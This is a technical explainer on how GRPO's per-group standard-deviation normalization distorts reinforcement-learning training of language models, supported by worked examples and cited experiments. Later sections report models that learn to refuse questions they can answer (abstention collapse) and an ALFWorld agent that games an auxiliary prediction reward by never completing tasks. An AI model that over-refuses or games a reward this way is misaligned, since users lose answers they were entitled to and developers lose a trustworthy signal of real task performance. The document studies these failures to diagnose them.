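In the earlier abstention example, a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and an error scores $-10$, so the policy should answer only when it is at least 91% sure. But in a pair with one answer and one abstention, normalization gives a correct answer an advantage of $+1$ and a wrong one $-1$. Training therefore pushes the policy toward answering whenever it is right more than half the time, as if an error scored $-1$. Pairs of two answers or two abstentions don't affect the choice between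 answering and abstaining.

Larger groups reduce this distortion because the standard deviation varies less between groups, but it can still matter in practice. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains models to abstain when their confidence is below a target, using rewards that depend on the target. Adding GRPO's division by the standard deviation made the abstention curves for different targets nearly overlap. The paper attributes this to the division weakening the differences in reward scale that distinguished the targets during training. Removing the division had no consistent effect on how well the models answered questions.

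### The ceiling on a normalized advantage

Division by a standard deviation also limits how large an advantage can be. Suppose a policy attempts a problem eight times and succeeds once, earning $R$ points. The group's mean is $R/8$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{7}R/8$, so the successful answer's advantage is

$$\frac{R - R/8}{\sqrt{7}\,R/8} = \sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$$

$R$ cancels, so the advantage is 2.65 whether the success earned 1 point or 1,000. Some code uses the sample formula for the standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by $G-1$ instead of $G$. The advantage is then 2.47 for any $R$.

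No set of eight rewards can produce a larger advantage. Normalized advantages add up to 0 and their squares add up to $G$. If one advantage is $x$, the others must add up to $-x$, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, at $x^2/(G-1)$. Hence

$$x^2 + \frac{x^2}{G-1} \le G, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x \le \sqrt{G-1}$$

The limit is 1 for a group of two and 7.9 for a group of 64. It also applies to penalties, so a single wrong answer among seven abstentions gets an advantage of $-2.65$ whether the penalty is 1 point or 10.

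Under GRPO, a successful answer gets a larger advantage when fewer other answers in its group succeed. An answer that succeeds where seven others fail has an advantage of 2.65, while each success in a group where half the answers succeed has an advantage of 1. Increasing the reward for success doesn't change either number.

Normalizing across a minibatch also limits how large an advantage can be, but an extreme reward affects more of the other answers. As a simplified example, suppose the code directly normalizes a minibatch of 64 rewards, of which one is 1,000, 32 are 1 and 31 are 0.

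| | Without the extreme reward | With the extreme reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 124 |
| Advantage of the reward of 1,000 | – | +7.94 |
| Advantage of a reward of 1 | about +1 | −0.122 |
| Advantage of a reward of 0 | about −1 | −0.130 |
| Gap between 1 and 0 | about 2 | 0.008 |

The extreme reward's advantage is already almost at its ceiling of $\sqrt{63} \approx 7.94$, so increasing the reward to a million would hardly change that advantage but would further shrink the gap between the advantages for rewards of 1 and 0. In this step, the policy learns almost nothing from the difference between 1 and 0. Answers that earned 1 get a negative advantage because the mean has risen to 16. That shift adds noise but no lasting bias, since a baseline shared by all actions cancels on average. Subtracting each group's own mean would avoid the wrong signs, but dividing by the batch's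 standard deviation would still shrink the gap to 0.008.

With GRPO, the same reward disrupts only its own group. If the 64 answers belong to eight prompts, the other seven groups are normalized without it. Both methods therefore lose information when a training run has occasional extreme rewards. Normalizing over the batch preserves the extreme reward's size relative to the others in that batch, but the policy loses almost everything else it could learn from the batch. Normalizing within each group preserves what the policy can learn from the other prompts, but removes any sign that the extreme reward was large compared with theirs.

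### How strongly a group moves the policy

For right-or-wrong rewards, it is possible to calculate exactly how strongly a GRPO group pushes the policy. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and $k$ of the $G$ answers are correct. The mean is $\mu = k/G$, and the standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)} = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Each correct answer has the advantage $(1-\mu)/\sigma$ and each wrong answer has $-\mu/\sigma$. Let $s_i$ be the gradient direction that makes answer $i$ more likely, and let $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ be the averages of these directions over the correct and the wrong answers. A fraction $\mu$ of the answers is correct and a fraction $1-\mu$ is wrong, so the group's average update is

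$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i A_i s_i = \mu\,\frac{1-\mu}{\sigma}\,\bar{s}_+ - (1-\mu)\,\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\,\bar{s}_- = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\sigma}\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

Since $\mu(1-\mu) = \sigma^2$, this simplifies to

$$\sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

Bay and Yearick published this result in July 2026 and call it the group-standard-deviation identity. The bracketed term is the direction from the wrong answers toward the correct ones, and its coefficient is the group's standard deviation. The result holds for the first gradient step on fresh data, before clipping has any effect, and leaves out the KL penalty.

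It may seem odd that dividing by $\sigma$ leaves an update proportional to $\sigma$. The reason is that the update without the division is proportional to $\sigma^2$, and the division removes only one of the two factors. If a correct answer earns $R$ points instead of 1, the coefficient is $R\sigma^2$ under mean-centering but still $\sigma$ under GRPO. For a group of eight and a reward of 1, the coefficients are:

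| Correct answers out of 8 | 0 or 8 | 1 or 7 | 2 or 6 | 3 or 5 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO ($\sigma$) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Mean-centering, Dr. GRPO ($\sigma^2$) | 0 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

Under both formulas, the coefficient is largest for an evenly split group and zero for a unanimous one. Between these cases, it is a smaller share of its maximum under Dr. GRPO than under GRPO. For a group with a single success, it is 44% of the maximum under Dr. GRPO and 66% under GRPO.

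The identity also applies to DAPO, another 2025 variant, which keeps GRPO's division. DAPO discards groups with a standard deviation of zero and samples others in their place, so every group in the batch contributes to the update. Bay and Yearick estimate that zero-deviation groups make up 59% of groups on Big-Math with four answers each, 44% with eight and 17% with 64. About 11% of the problems had recorded solve rates of exactly 0 or 1, and at those rates a group's answers would all be right or all be wrong, whatever its size.

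### Which problems get the most weight

Critics of GRPO's division by the standard deviation say it introduces a difficulty bias, giving too much weight to problems that the policy almost always or almost never solves. This bias exists only in comparison with mean-centering alone, which gives those problems even less weight. GRPO still learns less from them than from problems the policy solves half the time.

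The table gives the expected size of the update for a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time, as a percentage of the update for a problem it solves half the time. The percentages follow from Bay and Yearick's formulas if the direction in brackets has the same length for both problems.

| | Groups of 8 | Very large groups |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-centering | 19% | 19% |
| GRPO | 25% | 44% |

With rewards of 0 or 1, the difference is much smaller in groups of eight because the standard deviation of a mixed group ranges only from 0.33, when one answer's reward differs from the rest, to 0.5. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same limit: dividing by the group's standard deviation stays within a factor of 1.51 of dividing by a constant. A mixed group can have a standard deviation close to zero only if it is large.

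Bay and Yearick also applied their formulas to the solve rates in Big-Math. They counted a problem as extreme if its solve rate was below 10% or above 90%. In the limit of very large groups, extreme problems account for 13.9% of the total update under mean-centering and 24.7% under GRPO, while the share from problems solved 40% to 60% of the time falls from 22.8% to 17.5%. In a simulated training run with groups of eight, a common size, extreme problems accounted for 14.3% under mean-centering and 17.0% under GRPO, so dividing by the standard deviation shifted less than three percentage points of the total update.

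Each formula maximizes a different quantity. If $p$ is the probability of solving a problem, mean-centering maximizes the average of $p$ over all problems. GRPO with very large groups maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, whose slope is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Raising a solve rate from 5% to 6% increases this quantity about 2.2 times as much as raising one from 50% to 51%. Both averages are highest when the policy solves every problem, so the weighting affects the order in which the policy learns problems and any trade-offs between them.

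In the same simulation, the quarter of problems that started out hardest reached an average solve rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under mean-centering. DAPO was fastest, but needed 3.5 times as many samples. The policies had a separate parameter for each problem, whereas in a language model, learning one problem changes the answers to others. GRPO's coefficient is at least twice that of mean-centering, because $\sigma$ is never above 0.5. Unless the learning rates compensated for this, part of GRPO's lead came from taking larger steps.

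In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, a study from Meta, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter language model on software-engineering tasks using several formulas. Dr. GRPO mostly made the model usually solve problems it had sometimes solved before, without similar progress on the hardest ones, so extra attempts became less useful. They fitted a curve to the model's failure rate over repeated attempts at each task, and its steepness fell from 0.39 before training to 0.34 afterwards. With two formulas that weight hard problems more heavily, the steepness after training was 0.37 and 0.39.

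One of those formulas, MaxRL, divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation, which also cancels a common multiplier on the rewards. The other formula multiplies the centred reward by the share of failed attempts. The success of both suggests that emphasis on hard problems can help, but doesn't show that GRPO's division gives them the right amount of emphasis. GRPO's weight and Dr. GRPO's both peak at a solve rate of 50%. On competitive-programming problems, however, Decugis and colleagues got the best results over 100 attempts with weights that peaked at solve rates between 25% and 40%.

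### Removing the division when answers are right or wrong

If the group's standard deviation varies by a factor of only 1.51 in a run with groups of eight and rewards of 0 and 1, no longer dividing by it should change little beyond the overall step size. Most experimental results are consistent with this.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the division neither helped nor harmed training on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model trained for 80 steps on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reached an accuracy of 0.526 with standard GRPO, and 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs with Dr. GRPO. The difference between methods is no larger than the variation between runs, and Dr. GRPO also changes how training handles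 answer length. *GEPO* (2025), a paper on training across computers with delayed updates, reports slightly better performance without normalization.

The largest comparison between group and batch normalization is the recommender study by Li, Jiang and colleagues, who trained models to write lists of films, books or music. Each title earned a reward of 1 if a person had recommended it and 0 otherwise. They compared dividing by the group's standard deviation with dividing by the batch's in ten combinations of model and dataset, with one run for each. The group version did better on the test in six combinations and the batch version in four. The group version's largest lead in recall, the share of recommended titles that appeared in the list, was 1.2 points, and the batch version's was 0.35 points.

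*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) is an exception. It used Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached an average accuracy of 0.85 without the division and 0.60 with it, while a 3-billion-parameter model reached 0.84 without it and 0.86 with it. A bias in how GRPO weights problems should affect both models, so the smaller model's gap more likely reflects an unstable run or an unsuitable step size.

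Liu and colleagues trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter models on easy and hard mathematics problems, with and without dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the *batch's* rewards. Removing the division made training more stable and effective on the easy problems but made little difference on the hard ones. As a policy comes to solve nearly every easy problem, the standard deviation shrinks. At 98% correct it is 0.14, so a wrong answer has an advantage of $-7$, compared with about $-1$ without the division. The division thus keeps updates large when there is little left to learn. On the hard problems, the standard deviation stayed high throughout training.

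In the same study, subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the batch's standard deviation worked better than dividing by the group's standard deviation. One explanation, based on the identity, is that all problems in a batch share one divisor, so their relative weights are the same as with mean-centering alone. The divisor affects only the overall step size, which Liu and colleagues suggest was more stable as a result.

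### Removing the division when rewards are graded

Graded rewards can take values between 0 and 1, or any other value, so a mixed group can have a standard deviation as small as the scoring allows. If three answers score 0, 0.5 and 1, their advantages under GRPO are $-1.22$, 0 and $+1.22$. Scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 give the same advantages, although those answers are almost equally good.

Li, Zhang and colleagues explain that this is a problem when scores are noisy. They treat each score as the sum of an answer's true quality and a random error. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on every prompt, while the answers' true quality has a standard deviation of 0.1 on one prompt and 2 on another. Error then accounts for 96% of the variance in scores on the first prompt and 6% on the second. GRPO's division makes the advantages equally large on both prompts. With mean-centering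 alone, they are about four times as large on the second prompt, where the scores are more informative.

*RAGEN-2* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, proves that when GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards, the minimum variance of the noise in that prompt's update is inversely proportional to the variance of those rewards. The division also amplifies the useful part of the update, so the harm comes from giving noisy prompts more weight in the batch.

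Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the effect by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on scores from a reward model, with and without the division. GPT-4o then compared the trained model's answers with those of a reference model on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. Removing the division raised the trained model's win rate, corrected for length, from 48.7% to 52.6%. On creative-writing prompts from another benchmark, its win rate rose from 61.1% to 68.1%. Its answers also became slightly more varied. When training also rewarded diversity, removing the division raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 51.6% to 55.2% but left the creative-writing result about the same.

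These gains don't mean that the model learned which prompts were important. The previous section showed that differences in a reward model's scores reflect how strongly raters agree. Mean-centering therefore gives more weight to prompts where raters agree strongly.

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, also removed the division by each group's standard deviation. Their rewards combine a list of graded criteria, an overall score and automatic checks, all on a scale from 0 to 1. They subtract the group's mean and multiply the result by 6, equivalent to dividing every group by a standard deviation of 1/6. The constant keeps advantages about as large as GRPO's without giving extra weight to the differences in groups where all the answers are similar. Training improved faster than with the usual division.

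### When the division changes what the policy learns

In the examples so far, removing the division mostly changes how much each prompt counts, but in forecasting it can also change which answer is best. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to search the news and give probabilities for future events. They rewarded it with the Brier score in one run and a logarithmic score in another. The Brier score penalizes the squared difference between the stated probabilities and what happened. Both are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability.

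Every forecast in a group concerns the same event, so they are all scored against the same outcome. The standard deviation of their scores depends on that outcome. Ye and colleagues prove that mean-centering preserves the average direction of the update, while dividing by the standard deviation has the same effect as replacing the true probability $q(k)$ of each outcome $k$ with one proportional to

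$$\frac{q(k)}{\sigma_k}$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the scores when outcome $k$ occurs. The proof assumes very large groups and, for simplicity, this version of the formula leaves out the small constant in the divisor.

Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the policy's forecasts vary slightly around 80%. Small differences between the forecasts change the Brier score four times as much if the event doesn't happen as if it does, because the forecasts are then much further from the outcome. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference, so the likely outcome gets four times as much weight relative to the unlikely one as it should. The policy is then trained to report odds of 16 to 1 (a probability of 94%) instead of 4 to 1 (80%).

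The forecast would keep rising after it reached 94%. When forecasts vary only slightly, the formula makes the target odds equal to the true odds multiplied by the odds the policy currently reports. If the event is more likely than not, the target is always above the current forecast, so training pushes the policy toward certainty. Multiplying the Brier score by 10 would not change this, because the factor would cancel.

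The experiments fit this prediction. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, with and without the division. Under both scoring rules, the division made the forecasts' scores steadily worse, mainly because the stated probabilities became too confident and matched the actual frequencies less well. The outcome the model rated most likely was correct about as often in either case, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

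A similar problem can arise when an answer's reward depends on the other answers in its group, for example when a bonus encourages variety. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* calculates the probabilities a policy should end up giving two answers under such a bonus. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation shifted these probabilities by as much as 0.19. Models with 9 billion parameters, trained with groups of four and eight answers, ended up within 0.01 of the calculated values.

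The division sometimes helps when training combines several rewards. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. Removing the division lowered average accuracy only from 30.2% to 29.3%, but the share of correctly formatted outputs fell from 76.3% to 0% (averages over five runs). The model still learned to make correct calls, but its formatting reward never improved. How normalization affects the balance between rewards is a separate problem, because it can enlarge small terms as well as shrink large ones.

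### What recent models use

Published training methods use different formulas. *DeepSeekMath* introduced division by the group's standard deviation, and its algorithm spread with DeepSeek's later R1 reasoning model. Li, Jiang and colleagues list a 2025 Mistral AI report among the work that uses a batch-wide scale instead. Their recommenders, which have up to 35 billion parameters, keep the group's standard deviation because the rewards are 0 or 1.

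Several teams working with larger models or graded rewards have dropped the division. Ye and colleagues use mean-centering for their 106-billion-parameter forecaster and cite two earlier forecasting projects that did the same. Weng and colleagues use mean-centering with a fixed multiplier for models of up to 30 billion parameters. Decugis and colleagues start from Dr. GRPO's advantage but then adjust each problem's weight according to how often the model solves it.

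None of this establishes which formula was used to train the largest commercial models. The algorithm's name is not enough to tell, because authors often use "GRPO" both for versions that divide by the standard deviation and for versions that don't. A reader can check the setting that controls standard-deviation normalization, which Weng and colleagues list as disabled beside their advantage scale of 6. If it is enabled, it also matters whether the code computes the standard deviation over a group or a batch.

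## Look for penalties that normalization erases or magnifies

When a task has only two possible rewards, such as 0 and 1, dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the length of the average update but not its direction. *GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves this for updates on a single problem. With three or more possible rewards, the division can also change the direction, and with it which behaviour training reinforces.

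### When only the order of rewards matters

The effect is easiest to see in groups of two, where the better answer always gets an advantage of $+1$ and the worse one $-1$. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that training then favours answers that often beat another sampled answer, regardless of the margin.

Yang and colleagues give an example with three actions, whose rewards are 0, 1 and 3. The policy chooses each a third of the time, so the average reward is 4/3. The second action's reward is below average, so plain gradient ascent makes that action less likely. In groups of two, the second action has a higher reward than the first as often as it has a lower one than the third, so its normalized advantages cancel.

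| Average push on each action | Pays 0 | Pays 1 | Pays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient | −4/9 | −1/9 | +5/9 |
| GRPO, groups of two | −2/9 | 0 | +2/9 |

If the best action had a reward of 300 instead of 3, the true gradient would push the middle action down almost as hard as the worst one, but the GRPO row would stay the same. GRPO still raises the expected reward in this example, but it can lower the expected reward when outcomes depend on chance.

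### How the penalty for an error drops out

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, study the reward rule of the earlier abstention example with a penalty of any size: a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one $-\lambda$, and abstaining 0. A policy that is right with probability $q$ earns $q - \lambda(1-q)$ on average by answering, so it should answer when

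$$q > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 4.5$ the threshold is 0.82.

Suppose the policy answers so rarely that a group contains at most one answer. As the previous section showed, the size of a lone nonzero reward cancels, so the answer's advantage is $+\sqrt{G-1}$ if it is right and $-\sqrt{G-1}$ if it is wrong, whatever $\lambda$ is. The average advantage is $(2q-1)\sqrt{G-1}$, which is positive whenever $q$ exceeds one half, so GRPO trains the policy as if $\lambda$ were 1. For example, when $\lambda = 4.5$, answering a question that the policy gets right 70% of the time loses 0.65 points on average, but in groups of eight, a lone answer to that question has an average advantage of $+1.06$.

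The threshold shifts fully from 0.82 to 0.5 only if the policy answers much less often than once per group. When answers are more common, a group often contains both right and wrong ones, and the larger penalty then affects their relative advantages. In large groups with many answers, the threshold is correct again, although a harsher penalty still adds little to the push toward abstaining. In one calculation by Che and colleagues, for a question with $q = 0.3$, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 50 made that push 87 times as strong under plain gradient ascent but about twice as strong under GRPO.

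For questions with $q$ between 0.5 and 0.82, GRPO pushes a policy that rarely answers toward answering and one that often answers toward abstaining. The answer rate settles where these effects balance. For the 70% question with groups of eight, this rate is about 72% by exact calculation, although the best policy would never answer. Larger groups lower the rate.

Che and colleagues checked the cancellation by training a four-parameter decision layer on top of a frozen language model, using penalties of 1, 4 and 9 and group sizes of 64 and 256. When answers were rare, the push did not depend on the penalty at either group size.

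The cancellation does no harm when $\lambda$ is 1, because the correct threshold is then one half. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used that penalty to train two 8-billion-parameter models, and neither ended up refusing everything. The paper reports a related problem with making the reward for abstaining depend on a question's difficulty. This also changed the group's mean and standard deviation, so correct answers to hard questions got smaller advantages. Accuracy fell by 0.76 points in a single run, which is too little evidence to establish an effect. The paper's method avoids the problem by normalizing first and then adjusting only the advantages of abstentions.

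### How a policy comes to refuse everything

The same reward rule can fail in the opposite direction, so that the policy stops answering questions it knows. This can happen with or without the division. Let $p$ be the probability of answering and $v$ its log-odds, with $v_0$ the log-odds in the reference model. For a single question, the gradient with respect to $v$ is

$$p(1-p)\,\big[\,q - \lambda(1-q) - \beta\,(v - v_0)\,\big]$$

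where $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty, which should pull the policy back toward the reference model. The factor $p(1-p)$ is the one that slowed the two-action learner when it was nearly certain of its choice. Here it multiplies the reward and the KL pull alike. As the policy approaches total refusal, both fade away together.

In the analysis by Che and colleagues, the collapse needs three conditions:

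- Answering every question must lose points on average.
- Abstaining must be an action that the policy samples during training.
- Questions must share parameters through an output of limited range, so that a push to abstain on hard questions also lowers the answer rate on easy ones.

A policy with a separate parameter for each question does not collapse. With a small KL penalty it learns almost exactly the right threshold.

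The KL penalty cannot rule out total refusal, because a policy that refuses every question has a finite divergence of $\ln\frac{1}{1-p_0}$ per question, where $p_0$ is the reference model's answer rate. If $p_0$ is 88%, the divergence is 2.1, and a typical weight of $\beta = 0.01$ reduces the penalty to 0.02 points. In one calibrated example, refusing everything scores better than the original policy unless $\beta$ is above about 0.12, but training runs commonly use 0.001 to 0.05. A KL penalty measured in the other direction, from the reference model to the policy, would grow without limit as the policy's answer rate approached zero.

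The reward curve does not reveal that a policy is learning to stop answering. If answering loses points on average, the policy earns more by answering less, so the curve rises toward zero and flattens. Under plain gradient ascent or mean-centering, the remaining gap to zero shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to training time. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation makes it shrink faster until the policy averages less than one answer per group.

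Che and colleagues then trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B on short trivia questions, with three random seeds. The model had to begin its response with one of two tokens, meaning "answer" or "refuse". On 500 questions that it usually got right, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten updates, and was below 0.0001 by step 8,000. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run that differed only in removing the reward updates from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000.

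A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten updates, stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps, and then recovered on most of the questions. All these full-model runs used RLOO, which subtracts a mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, so mean-centering alone does not prevent the collapse. The training mixture was built so that answering every question would lose points. It is still unknown how often ordinary training data penalizes answering everything this way, or whether the collapse happens when a model can phrase its refusals freely.

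### A sure 0.9 against an 80% chance of 1

Gupta (2026), in *Marginally Correct Tool Caches Can Reverse Group-Normalized Policy Updates*, gives a simple case in which GRPO favours the worse action. The safe action always earns a reward of 0.9. The gamble earns 1 80% of the time and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is 0.8. At the start, the policy chooses each action half the time. In the table, a positive update makes the gamble more likely.

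| Group size | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient | −0.025 | −0.025 | −0.025 | −0.025 |
| Mean-centering | −0.022 | −0.023 | −0.024 | −0.025 |
| GRPO | +0.112 | +0.006 | −0.060 | −0.079 |

Only the signs are comparable between the rows, because the division changes the scale. With groups of eight, GRPO trains the policy to gamble, but with groups of 32 or more it trains it to take the sure payment.

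The reason is that each group has its own divisor. Take groups of eight in which four attempts are safe and four are gambles:

| Failed gambles in the group | None | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 41% | 41% | 15% |
| Standard deviation of the rewards | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Push toward gambling, mean-centering | +0.025 | −0.038 | −0.100 |
| Push toward gambling, GRPO | +0.50 | −0.12 | −0.25 |

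When no gamble in a group fails, the gambles score only 0.1 higher than the other responses, but that gap is the group's only variation, so dividing by the standard deviation magnifies it. When a gamble fails, the loss raises the standard deviation and so reduces its own effect. GRPO therefore gives small, frequent wins far more weight relative to large, rare losses than their sizes justify.

Making the loss larger barely helps. Suppose a failed gamble scored minus a million points instead of zero. Groups without a failure would reinforce gambling exactly as before, and a failure's advantage still could not fall below $-\sqrt{7}$. The average update for groups of eight would fall only from $+0.112$ to about $+0.08$, so training would still favour the gamble.

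Larger groups work because nearly every group of 64 contains some failures, so the divisors are all similar. Rarer failures require larger groups. Even if every answer carried a 1-in-1,000 risk of disaster, only about 6% of groups of 64 would contain a disaster.

Larger groups stop helping if all the gambles in a group share one outcome. This can happen when a model calls a tool with random results and the training system saves time by running the tool once and reusing the result. Each group then contains only two different rewards, 0.9 and the shared result, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap between them, leaving only their order. Gupta shows that the average update is proportional to the probability that the gamble wins minus the probability that it loses, here $0.8 - 0.2$. With 64 answers per group, the update is $+0.298$, compared with $-0.079$ when each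 gamble has its own outcome. Mean-centering gives $-0.025$ in both cases. Forecasting is similar because one event determines the score of every forecast in a group.

Gupta also ran scripted calls through TVCache, an existing system for reusing tool results. In a test with 32 calls, 16 went to a tool scripted to alternate between 1 and 0. TVCache ran that tool only once and returned 1 all 16 times. TVCache is designed for tools without randomness. Gupta did not train a language model, so the effect on real training runs remains unmeasured.

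### How a tiny penalty grows to full size

The division can also magnify a reward term the designer meant to be negligible. Suppose four wrong answers have lengths of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, and the reward subtracts 0.01 for every 8,000 tokens. The rewards run from −0.00125 to −0.005. Only the length penalty separates them, so GRPO gives the shortest answer an advantage of $+1.34$ and the longest $-1.34$. A penalty 30 times as large would produce the same advantages. If the 4,000-token answer were correct and earned 1 point, the advantages of the three wrong answers would differ by less than 0.01.

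Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, tested length terms on Qwen3-1.7B, using groups of 16. Every run in the table below gave correct answers a bonus of up to 0.3 for being short, and some also included a length term for wrong answers, weighted 0.01 to 0.10. The table shows results on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, after 1,200 steps.

| Weight of the length term on wrong answers | Accuracy | Average tokens |
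|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| 0, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| 0, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
| 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 |
| 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

A tenfold change in the weight made little difference to the final accuracy, as expected from the cancellation. Lee and colleagues conclude that length terms on wrong answers cause the collapse. The table supports this only weakly, because one of the two runs without such a term also collapsed. Their printed formula for these runs also penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones, which should make wrong answers longer. The brevity bonus is a more likely common cause. When a model solves most problems, many groups contain only correct answers, and the bonus then accounts for all of the spread in their rewards.

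As lengths become similar, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies small differences in reward by a larger factor, but no advantage in a group of 16 can exceed 3.9. Their statement that advantages can grow without limit is therefore wrong.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) provides better evidence because two of its training runs differ only in the division. Qwen3 models learned to do household tasks in ALFWorld, a text game, and earned 10 points for completing a task. At each step the model also predicted features of what it would see next, and it earned 0.1 times the change in its prediction accuracy since the previous step. These changes largely cancel over an episode, so they can alter the total reward by at most 0.1.

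Even in groups where every attempt failed, the prediction reward produced advantages of 5 to 9, positive or negative. These could exceed the usual maximum for four attempts because the code normalized up to 200 numbers together, covering all the steps of those attempts. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's average success rate over the last six evaluations.

| Training | Success |
|---|---|
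| GRPO, no prediction reward | 49.5% |
| GRPO with prediction reward | 1.0% |
| The same, discarding groups where every attempt failed | 39.6% |
| Mean-centering with prediction reward | 51.6% |
| Mean-centering, no prediction reward | 52.6% |

The collapsed model predicted its next observation perfectly, used all 50 steps of every episode and never completed a task. It had learned to stay where nothing surprising happened. This behavior made failed groups more common, and attempts in those groups differed mainly in their prediction reward. Lowering that reward's coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01 barely changed the size of the advantages, and the model still collapsed. Models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters collapsed too.

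Most of these results come from one random seed, but a gap of 50 points is much larger than the noise between evaluations. Another run replaced the prediction reward with random rewards that the model could not influence, keeping the variance the same. Success fell to 23.4%. Magnified noise therefore slows learning, but a complete collapse to zero seems to require a reward that the policy can learn to collect.

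### Signs in the training logs

The average reward can rise during either kind of failure, so the logs should also include its components. The most useful quantity is the standard deviation within each group, computed separately for the main reward and for each small term. If a length penalty supplies most of the spread in many groups, GRPO is mainly optimizing for length in those groups. Another sign of this problem is a sharp drop in the number of groups with zero spread after a small term is added to the reward. The spread is also worth tracking because dividing by a small one amplifies noise, according to *RAGEN-2*.

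If a policy can abstain, it helps to plot its answer rate alongside its reward. A reward that rises toward zero while the answer rate falls is consistent with the collapse described above. Forcing the model to answer a fixed set of questions shows whether it has lost the knowledge or is only abstaining.

Wang tested an alarm that goes off when the policy's choices have become less varied, its prediction accuracy is at least 95%, and its episodes run to at least 95% of the maximum length. The alarm went off 13 to 73 steps before three collapses that had not been used to design it, with at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs. Early warning matters because switching to mean-centering after the collapse did not reverse it.

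A sudden rise in the KL divergence from the reference model is another sign. In the recommender study by Li and colleagues, one version of the reward was the share of people who had named a title, so a single vote out of 40 could account for all the variation in reward within a group. In one run, the divergence rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. A different model trained normally on the same reward when the researchers also controlled the length of its lists.

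The most direct way to check whether the division has changed the objective requires only the logged rewards. A developer can compute the advantages with and without the division, then average each version within each type of behaviour, such as answering or abstaining. If the two averages for a behaviour have opposite signs, the division is reversing whether training encourages or discourages it.

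### Repairs and their costs

Mean-centering fixes the problem with the gamble, with or without shared tool results, and it prevented the collapse in ALFWorld. Its main drawback is that the overall scale of the rewards matters again, so the learning rate has to be set to match that scale. When training combines several rewards, a small but useful one can also lose its influence, as the formatting reward did in the tool-calling experiment described earlier.

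Small groups remain a problem under mean-centering. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) examined a run with four answers per group in which 69% of the logged groups produced no gradient, and the model gained only 2.9 points over its starting accuracy. With eight answers per group, average accuracy reached 81.7%. Restoring the division would not have helped, because a group whose answers are all correct or all wrong has zero advantages either way. Scoring each correct answer $+1$ and each wrong one $-1$, without comparing answers within the group, gave 85.8% with eight answers.

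Larger groups take more computation and solve fewer of these problems. They are more likely to include a rare loss, but they don't help when the whole group has the same outcome. In ALFWorld, training collapsed with groups of 4, 8 and 16. The distortion also doesn't always shrink steadily as groups grow. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* found that it rises and falls with group size when rewards depend on the other answers in the group.

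DAPO discards unanimous groups, but this does not stop the collapse into abstention. Che and colleagues prove that it leaves the average reward push per sampled answer unchanged. Discarding these groups also weakens the KL penalty, because the penalty acts once per update and each update now uses many more samples.

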